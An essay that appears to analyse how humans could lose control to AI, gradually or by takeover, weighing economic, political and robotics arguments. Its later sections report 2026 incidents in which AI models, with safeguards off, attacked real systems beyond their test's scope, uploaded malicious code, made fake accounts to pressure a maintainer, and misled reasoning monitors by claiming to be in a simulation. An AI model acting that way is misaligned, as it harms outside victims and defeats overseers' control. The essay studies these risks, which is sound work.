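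This argument differs from the one about the apex species. LeCun had said that humans would stay in charge even when AI surpassed them in everything, but in Seoul he relied on AI not having done so yet. That claim could become false, and he already makes an exception for two fields. If he is right that progress will be gradual, that is a good reason to doubt a sudden seizure of power, but it leaves open whether people would keep control as AI gradually took over more of their work.

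## How humans could lose control without any AI seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. A government that wants an army needs people who will fight in it, and a company that wants to sell bread needs customers with wages. If AI does the work instead, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

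Humans could lose control without anyone intending it. A company replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, a ministry replaces its caseworkers because software is faster, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot because it answers at three in the morning. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that individual decisions can be reasonable even if together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course.

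### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions partly through explicit choices, such as voting or deciding what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. A state may build schools because voters ask for them, but also because it will need engineers in twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

Most people influence the economy by earning wages and spending them. If AI does more of the work, wages may make up a smaller share of all income, and wage-earners' wants would then determine less of what companies produce. Companies could sell more of their output, such as chips, electricity and data centres, to one another. Managers would also be under pressure to stop involving people in every decision, because doing so would make their company slower than its rivals.

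Ideas and customs have so far needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A sect that forbids its members to work or have children usually dies out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical essay, praises the point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AI can do the work, a culture could be bad for people and still thrive, especially if AI systems write and recommend most of what people read.

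States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from something like oil, needs its taxpayers much less. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, predicts that states that live off AI companies will neglect their citizens as rentier states do. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But Saudi Arabia does illustrate a different problem, since its government supports its citizens without letting them choose who rules. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of income does not by itself end citizens' control of their government.

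The paper recommends that governments pass the token tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after people. However, the tax would make governments more dependent on AI companies for revenue. It would protect citizens only if they could make sure they kept receiving the money.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to act together. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored their communications. People in modern democracies can both withhold work and coordinate. If AI drives the lorries and runs the factories, withholding work will no longer give them power, even if nobody is unemployed, because the remaining jobs will be in areas such as care, teaching and the arts, where a strike would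 not bring down a government.

That may underestimate the bargaining power of care workers. A strike by nurses or childcare workers would cause serious trouble even for people with plenty of robots, as long as they still wanted humans to do those jobs. As a counterexample, the essay also mentions that retired people have no work to withhold but are the most powerful group of voters in many Western countries. Their power rests on rules that working people, including the police and the army, have reasons to keep. Nobody knows how long such rules would last if hardly anyone's work were necessary.

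### How loss in one system speeds loss in the others

At present, people can often use one system to correct another. Voters make governments restrain companies, for example, and journalists expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state all at once, so that people couldn't use any one of them to repair the others.

Suppose five AI companies come to pay half of a country's taxes. When the government proposes requiring a human to review every dismissal and loan refusal, the companies say they will build their next data centres abroad, and the government drops the plan. More companies then automate these decisions, and the five pay an even larger share of the country's taxes. Meanwhile, most people get their news from the five companies' models. Even if that news is accurate, fewer voters will think of asking for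 anything else if it presents automated decisions as normal, and the next government will have less reason to propose human review again.

This process could begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete first against teams of people and AI. If the people in these teams mostly pass on what the AI suggests, the teams' work may reflect human values less well than work done without AI, but the teams could still win because they are faster or cheaper.

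These losses need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count humans as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country that automated its tax office could elect a government that rehired the staff, as long as some people still knew how to do the work.

### Getting richer while losing ground

Humans can lose relative power for decades while their incomes rise. This would happen if humans initially directed 99 per cent of a country's income and AI systems directed 1 per cent, but human-directed income grew by 3 per cent a year and AI-directed income by 30 per cent.

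| Year | Human-directed income | AI-directed income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |

After 20 years, human-directed income is up by about 81 per cent, but its share of total income has fallen to about 48 per cent. Most of the fall comes in the second decade, since humans still direct 91 per cent of income after ten years. Anyone who warned of a loss of control at that point would have to convince people whose living standards had been rising for a decade.

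The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If AI-directed income grew by 10 per cent a year, humans would still direct about 96 per cent after 20 years. The example also assumes both growth rates stay constant, although few things grow by 30 per cent a year for long. It assumes no money moves between the two groups, but a government could tax AI-directed income and give the proceeds to people. If the tax slowed the growth of AI-directed income to 20 per cent, the human share after 20 years would be about 82 per cent, before counting the money people received.

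The most questionable assumption is that we can tell who "directs" income. If an AI system invests a pensioner's savings and she could move them tomorrow, she still directs them in the sense that matters here. But her control would be mostly formal if she could not tell good management from bad and had nobody else to ask.

A relative loss can also turn into an absolute one. Suppose companies run by AI buy so much land and energy that the things a family needs double in price. A family whose income has risen by 81 per cent could buy about 10 per cent less of them than before.

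### The objection that owners will protect themselves

The strongest objection is that people with power will notice they are losing it and do something about it. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, on the forum LessWrong, says that the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger consider gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

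Suppose that every AI system reliably does what its owner wants. A shareholder in a company run by AI could ask her own AI adviser whether a proposed change to the company would make her lose control. If the adviser said yes, she would vote against the change. Ministers and board members could do the same. Each would only have to protect their own position, without caring about humanity or cooperating with anyone. Some humans would therefore stay in power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly concludes that the most convincing accounts of humans gradually losing power either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans.

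One reply is that owners who insist on staying in charge may lose to owners who don't. For example, two rival teams of people and AI might both tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, but only team B requires its AI to keep the humans in charge. If that requirement slows team B down and only the stronger team survives, team A will win, though its humans may no longer be running it.

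Whether this works depends on how often team B loses strength relative to team A. If it loses 10 per cent once, while it makes sure that its AI is trustworthy, it will have 90 per cent of team A's strength from then on and could easily survive. If it falls behind by 1 per cent every week because people have to keep checking the AI, it will have about 59 per cent of team A's strength after a year and 7 per cent after five. Defenders of the objection expect a single loss. They argue that team B's AI could pursue power exactly as team A's does and let the humans decide how to use it. Their critics expect the checking to continue, because people will never be certain that each new system is as trustworthy as the last.

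Another reply is that powerful people have less freedom than the objection requires. A chief executive does much of her job the way she does because otherwise the company would fail or the board would dismiss her. AI systems also follow policies set by the companies that make them, and few put one person's interests above everything else. If a minister asked how to dismantle the arrangements that were making him irrelevant, his AI adviser might decline to help. Many people might not ask, and a perfectly obedient assistant could keep bad news from someone who prefers not to hear it.

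The objection that owners would not overlook losing everything they had seems right, at least if AI did what they wanted at little extra cost. That condition is hard to meet, given how often some models on sale in late 2026 cheat on ordinary tasks. The objection also doesn't apply to most people, who own very little.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge disputes the common view that humans will be able to live off AI's profits without working. On that view, humans would collect the profits because they own the land, factories and shares today. Millidge mainly compares humans with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran most governments before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without a political revolution.

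The aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital. Factories and railways grew much faster than farms, and industrialists who had started with small loans overtook families with huge estates. The landowners could have bought a share of everything new, but that is hard to do. Even today, someone who invests in a stock market index fund owns the established companies but misses most start-ups while they are growing fastest. Shareholders also have limited control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business. This gap in knowledge would be wider if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any shareholder could follow.

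An owner can lose dominance through small, repeated losses. Suppose humans own everything at first, but in each round of growth 1 per cent of their share passes to AI systems that keep and reinvest it. Humans will own half of the economy after 69 rounds. If 10 per cent passes each time, they will own less than half after seven.

Owning capital kept some of the aristocrats' descendants rich, but they no longer decide what happens in their countries. Many other noble families lost their money as well.

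The comparison has a more serious weakness. Industrialists overtook the landowners because they were working for themselves. If they had been the landowners' loyal servants, the landowners would have ended up with the factories too. So the history shows what happens to owners when somebody else has both the ability and the legal right to build a fortune. AI systems may soon have the ability, but the law does not let them own property.

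Lawyers are already discussing arrangements that might come close to this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a human-owned company, called an A-corp, through which AI agents would act and bear liability. The paper considers the objection that A-corps could hasten gradual disempowerment and leave AI systems in control of a large part of the economy. It replies that AI will become economically important anyway, and that protection against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political, since humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans would keep those powers in law, but that doesn't guarantee that governments will keep responding to voters they no longer need, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

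### Power in fewer human hands

If AI does obey its owners, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with power over everyone else. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to an essay by Rudolf Laine, summarises his argument that once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody will be able to rise by being good at a job. Laine also argues that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's savings will grow at the same rate.

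If one person has $1 million and another has $10,000, and both fortunes grow by 20 per cent a year, after ten years they will have about $6.2 million and $62,000. The poorer person is much better off, but the richer one still has a hundred times as much, and always will unless somebody spends, gives away or taxes the money.

Laine is at least as worried about the incentives of those in power. At present, money is often a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos had billions of dollars when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX, which started two years later with much less money, overtook it. Outstanding engineers are rare and hard to identify, and money can't always attract them. But anyone who could pay for the computers could have a thousand copies of the best AI worker. A newcomer with a good idea and no money would then have little chance against an established rival.

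For the past two centuries, states have also gained from educated, fairly free and prosperous citizens, who make a country rich and strong. A state whose wealth and army came from AI could still treat its citizens well, but it would no longer gain much by doing so. A basic income would keep people fed without restoring their leverage, because the state could reduce it and they would have nothing to withhold in return.

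This seems to contradict the lesson of the aristocracy. Laine expects today's owners to become almost impossible to dislodge, while Millidge expects new fortunes to dilute theirs, but they are describing different conditions. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, those owners are likely to keep their wealth. If AI systems or the companies they run can build up wealth that nobody effectively controls, the old owners' share will shrink. Most people would have little power in either case.

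The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Different people have often held them. A popular singer, for example, can influence millions of people but cannot arrest anyone. Each source has depended on the cooperation of many people. Would-be dictators have so far had to persuade enough soldiers and officials that the others would go along. AI could help one group gain all four by reducing the number of people needed, and so the number who can refuse, as with the analysts at Project Maven.

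AI workers could remove this obstacle just by being obedient, even if they were no cleverer than people. A perfectly aligned AI system could be more dangerous to a democracy than a slightly disobedient one if the person it obeyed wanted to be a dictator. Some researchers want AI systems to follow the law even when their operators tell them not to, and important orders to require approval from several people.

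Freely downloadable models would spread power somewhat more widely, since anyone can copy them. But running millions of copies takes data centres and advanced chips, which only a few companies can supply.

### What people will value

Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argued in 2022 that AI would not take over the world, but Barak also regards concentration of power as a possible "default path". In *All Watched Over* (2026), he notes that computers entered people's homes because they became smaller and cheaper in the 1970s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive. He worries that the few organisations able to afford these systems will capture all the value the systems produce, or that people will give AI more control for the sake of economic or military advantage.

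But he denies that market forces will compel people to do so, because "the economy is ultimately about what humans value". People want gold largely because other people want it, and its price has little to do with its usefulness. People might likewise keep paying for things because a human made or chose them, even if a machine could do better. Barak expects AI to radically change what people value, in ways that are hard to predict, and he is not sure that ideas such as productivity, labour and capital will still make sense. He thinks people and legislators can choose how much efficiency to give up for individual freedom.

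This is a good answer to anyone who treats the market as beyond human control. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, but people still watch humans play. The answer is less convincing about whose preferences will count. A market responds to people's wishes in proportion to what they can spend, so if most people have little money, it will respond mostly to the tastes of a few. Competition between armies doesn't depend on consumers' tastes. A country that preferred human generals for their own sake could lose a war to one that did not.

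Barak's political remedy is to prevent any government, company or AI system from having a monopoly on intelligence, which he compares with the checks and balances of the US constitution. He also thinks that refusing to have anything to do with AI makes people less able to influence it.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He says both describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with plenty of positive feedback, in which one loss leads to another, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes people to reverse it.

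Jedlička gives many examples of opposition to new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over the use of AI, activists have held hunger strikes outside AI companies, and some people have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or companions depend on AI, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence.

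He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

His own term, "social singularity", means a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect AI to surpass them, whether or not it has. It resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But if enough people expected to lose control to AI, they might stop the development that would have caused the loss.

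Jedlička is right that resistance is a serious omission, and his point about differences between countries weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global. But his historical cases support him less than they seem to. The machine-breakers lost, as he partly concedes by saying that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment removes that leverage. If they are right, resistance will work best early on, while most people are still getting richer and have the least reason to resist.

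Differences between countries could also make things worse. A country that restricted AI might preserve its citizens' influence and set an example for others, or it might fall behind economically and militarily and abandon the restrictions. Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He gives good reasons to expect a rougher transition, but he has not shown that the outcome would be different.

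### What the economic figures show so far

If AI were already making human work unnecessary, we would expect workers to receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. In the United States, labour's share of output in businesses other than farms fell to 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since measurement began in 1947, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The International Business Times reports a measure for the whole economy, in which pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter.

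These figures do not show that AI is the cause. Labour's share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed several things, including trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Labour's share equals the labour cost of producing one unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it can also fall because prices rise faster than labour costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that unit labour costs rose by 1.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter. If businesses had raised their prices by 3 per cent over that year, a labour share of 54.1 per cent would have fallen to about 53.3 per cent, even if no machine had replaced anyone.

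A falling labour share also does not show that humans are losing income to AI, because money that does not go to workers goes mainly to the owners of companies and property, who are people. It is therefore better evidence that power is concentrating among fewer people than that humans as a whole are losing it.

Measured productivity shows little sign of mass replacement of workers. Output per hour was 2.9 per cent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, on preliminary figures, and Indeed Hiring Lab calls the economy's growth path "steady, if unspectacular". By the third quarter the annual gain was 2.1 per cent, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to a later release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI were doing a large part of the country's work, output per hour should be rising much faster, although official statistics may be slow to pick up improvements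 in quality. The early figures are also unreliable. The first estimate of real hourly pay growth in the year to the first quarter was 1.4 per cent, but in June the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at only 0.6 per cent.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In this figure, a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose AI agents approve its spending. A better indicator of disempowerment would be the share of important decisions that people could still understand and reverse, but no statistical agency measures that.

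### The view that peaceful displacement need not be bad

Some people think humans will probably lose power to AI and do not mind, as long as it happens peacefully. One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* writes that human disempowerment is fine if "a better and smarter system" replaces human control. On this view, it doesn't matter who holds power if the system works well.

Some people develop the argument further by comparing AI systems to children, as the Quillette essay does. They point out that parents do not regard it as a catastrophe when the next generation takes over. They argue that if AI systems can have experiences and aims of their own, preferring humans just because they are human is a kind of favouritism. They also cite the aristocracy. Many aristocrats gained individually from industrialisation, and some became industrialists. Their descendants have medicine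 and comforts that no medieval lord could buy, and few people today think the old order should have survived for the sake of its rulers.

The argument is right that a loss of relative power is not always a wrong. Most people are glad that aristocrats lost theirs, but mainly because other people gained freedom and a say in how they were governed. Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can benefit from anything, so a world run by them might contain no new beneficiaries. If they can benefit, that is a reason to share power with them, but humans could do that without giving up all of their own.

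Parents also usually have some assurance that their children will care about them. Humans would be relying on AI systems to extend moral concern to them after losing any means of insisting on it. Changing their values to approve of whoever ended up in charge would not help, since people could approve of any outcome that way, including a cruel one. If people gave up control and later found that the "better and smarter system" treated them badly, they would need the power they had given up to change it.

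## What humans still control, and what would have to change for them to lose it

As of December 2026, people still control nearly everything that AI systems need. They run and repair the factories that make AI chips and the power stations that supply data centres. People own the companies that build AI, and the law does not let an AI system own anything. Soldiers and police officers take orders from other people. If a model misbehaves, the company running it can cut off its access or shut down the computers it runs on.

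These advantages protect people only if they can use them. A law against theft does little if nobody notices the theft, and people may not be willing to press an off switch that would also shut down hospitals.

### Five conditions for losing control

Five changes could cause humans to lose control. AI systems might pursue aims that their owners reject. They might gain money, computers or access without permission. They might become self-sufficient. People might be unable or unwilling to switch them off. Whoever commands armed force might no longer need other people to use it. A takeover and a gradual loss of control require different combinations of these changes.

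| Condition | Takeover by AI | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues aims its owners reject | Required | Not required |
| AI gains resources without permission | Required, unless people have already handed over enough | Not required, because people hand them over |
| AI becomes self-sufficient | Required only if AI is to survive without humans | Not required, but makes the loss harder to reverse |
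| People cannot or will not switch AI off | Required | Required, mainly in the form "will not" |
| Those who command force no longer need other people | Not required, but makes a takeover much easier | Required for most people to lose all their leverage |

If an AI system seized a country because its owner told it to, that would be a human coup, so a takeover by AI requires aims that its owners reject. Humans could lose control gradually without any such conflict. A prime minister who signs whatever her AI advisers recommend could lose control to them even if their aims match hers exactly.

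An AI system could in principle take over without armed machines by deceiving human soldiers. If humans lose control gradually, ordinary people keep some influence over their rulers as long as the rulers need them to fight.

### Lee's case that AI needs people

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a rogue AI system would lack the physical means to take over. He accepts that AI may become more intelligent than people, but says that controlling the world also takes labour, raw materials and infrastructure, and that the system would start with none of these.

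His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready, President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use them.

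An AI system that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Large staffs constantly fix the phone networks and data centres that look automatic to customers. Lee says that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop, along with any AI system connected to it. Few if any robots could mend a power line or replace a failed server, and those robots would need people to repair them too.

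Readers objected that an AI system could hire people. One pointed out on Understanding AI that he can earn money at a remote job and use it to pay for work in cities he will never visit. Lee answered that even a trillion dollars would not buy anyone a secret army this way. Large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.

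Lee's answer about a secret army is convincing, but an AI system might not need to build one. It could try to take control of the armed drones that governments already make openly. Another reader noted that workers in an Amazon warehouse follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack, so an AI system in control of the computer could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure, and having on-site workers run power stations on separate networks.

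Lee takes some comfort from past attacks on physical facilities. An expert he consulted listed the three most significant in 15 years. In one, in 2015, hackers cut power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. Lee thinks such attacks would still be only a nuisance if AI made them 100 times as common and ten times as damaging. By his own figures, that would mean about 20 serious attacks a year, and one ten times as bad as the Ukrainian attack would leave two million people without power. Humanity would survive this, but "nuisance" is too mild. The Ukrainian workers succeeded because they could still run the grid by hand, the kind of skill Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

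### How soon machines could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has described what it would take to end this dependence. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build and repair the power stations. She thinks AI might reach this point within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

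Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee puts the chance that AI will be self-sufficient within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median guess is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. He has reported on robots for years and found that they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere.

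Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are held back more by their hardware or by the AI that controls it. Lee thinks no robot hand comes close to a human one, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can hold something firmly without crushing it. Cotra thinks the larger problem is the hand's control system, which better AI would fix. Binder (2026) supports her view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s and have also used such machines to perform surgery. Amputees have also farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

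These examples suggest that a clumsy hand can do a great deal if something competent guides it. They are a weaker answer to Lee's other complaint, that robots break down too often, because a surgical robot works in a hospital with technicians who can repair it.

Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Lee thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. If production doubled every year from that level and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production tripled every year, that would take just over nine years. But if each robot lasted only a week, factories would have to make 5.2 billion a year to keep 100 million working.

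Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore depends on very fast growth or some other kind of machine. She expects specialised robots to do part of the work, and thinks highly intelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a new technology like that could take decades to develop.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that chip production is a bottleneck for AI companies, so they will have good reason to train AI to do this work. She also expects AI to get better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s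 crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that she expects AI to beat the best experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, and to be able to run chip production and repairs without human labour one or two years later.

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once AI could do all human work, though he thinks today's systems are not close to that. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machinery that an aluminium smelter needs. At present it makes little sense to keep adding factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could put most of its output into further growth, and Binder calculates that it could double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in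 well under two years.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. So even if AI could do all human thinking tomorrow, it would still depend on people for physical work for some time.

Binder doesn't think a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Lee argues that shortages could come sooner because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1 per cent of the job that its robots can't do, retraining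 an accountant in Leeds doesn't help.

The people who did those last tasks could have a lot of power, since they could stop everything else by refusing to work. But they would have to know what they were contributing to, and act together. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, far too many for an AI system to bribe or threaten. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she thinks a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover. She would like somebody to work out the real number and track it.

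We can't infer from either forecast how long humans will keep control, because AI could rule people while still needing them. Cotra says so, and Lee accepts a version of this claim. He thinks an AI system could run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, treat human labour directed by AI as the first phase of rapid industrial growth, before machines can reproduce without people.

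### AI systems that broke into real computers

The best evidence on whether AI systems pursue aims that their owners reject comes from security tests that went wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models that resulted from a configuration mistake. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. They had also asked the models to break into something without saying which systems were off limits.

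The model that worried Anthropic most was Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It needed an account, and first tried to find money to pay for a phone number to register with. When that failed, it found a free way to sign up. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database.

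Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the outside world was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

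In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so these figures may not predict what they would do outside one.

In a separate incident in July, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) again switched off the cyber safeguards, but this time they gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

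*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's newer models seem to be improving on this measure, but in September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

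Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task, worked with other copies or tried to avoid oversight. The models pursued a goal that people had given them but used methods their makers rejected, much as agents do when they cheat for a high score. This is very different from wanting to rule anyone. But an ordinary goal could still lead a system to resist human control, as in Russell's example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables the person who might switch it off.

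### What AI could take without permission

A tendency to exceed instructions matters more in a system that is good at breaking into computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In April, a model had for the first time completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

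Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a test network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in these tests before.

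The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that their cyber safeguards were off, that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder well before 15 hours had passed. The models were doing what the testers had asked, so the result is evidence of what they can do, not of what they would choose to do. Still, the result and the summer's incidents make Lee's separate networks for power stations look more urgent than they did in 2023.

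Gaining access is still much easier than keeping control of valuable resources. Mythos 5 failed to get the money for a phone number. To run many copies of itself, a system would need large numbers of advanced chips, and their owners would probably notice if the chips were being used for something else.

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, before these events, was a wider assessment by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the ability to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models increasingly recognised when someone was testing them. Anthropic's four incidents do not contradict the report's main conclusion, since the company found no attempt by its models to evade oversight. But the improvement the report described has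 been fast, at least in hacking.

### Whether people could switch AI off

Anthropic could have stopped any of its four incidents by ending the run, but it did not know they were happening. One break-in took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first automated stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 400 working years, so using AI was the only practical choice. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own model to find out what its models had done.

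Monitoring can fail, as Anthropic found when it tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did well, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5 had argued that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

People can also be unwilling to switch off a system they know is misbehaving. OpenAI's researchers said they would rather lose a large share of their staff than their best coding agents, and an airline or bank that ran on AI might find it even harder to stop using it. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, although few people have the equipment to run a very large one.

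Writing on Understanding AI, Lee says he expects people to keep AI on "a fairly tight leash". He argues that strategic decisions rarely have to be made quickly and that many involve choosing between values, so people will want to make them personally. His readers replied that companies and armies that removed people from decisions would beat those that didn't. Lee is probably right about a company's annual budget, where an extra week does little harm. He is less likely to be right about an air defence system with seconds to react, or about the many small daily decisions that nobody thinks of as strategic.

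### Power over companies and power over their systems

Governments can force AI companies to do things they don't want to do. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking ability.

A longer dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The law firm Herbert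 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also put pressure on the companies. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed it was investigating both companies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead it to change how it designs its models.

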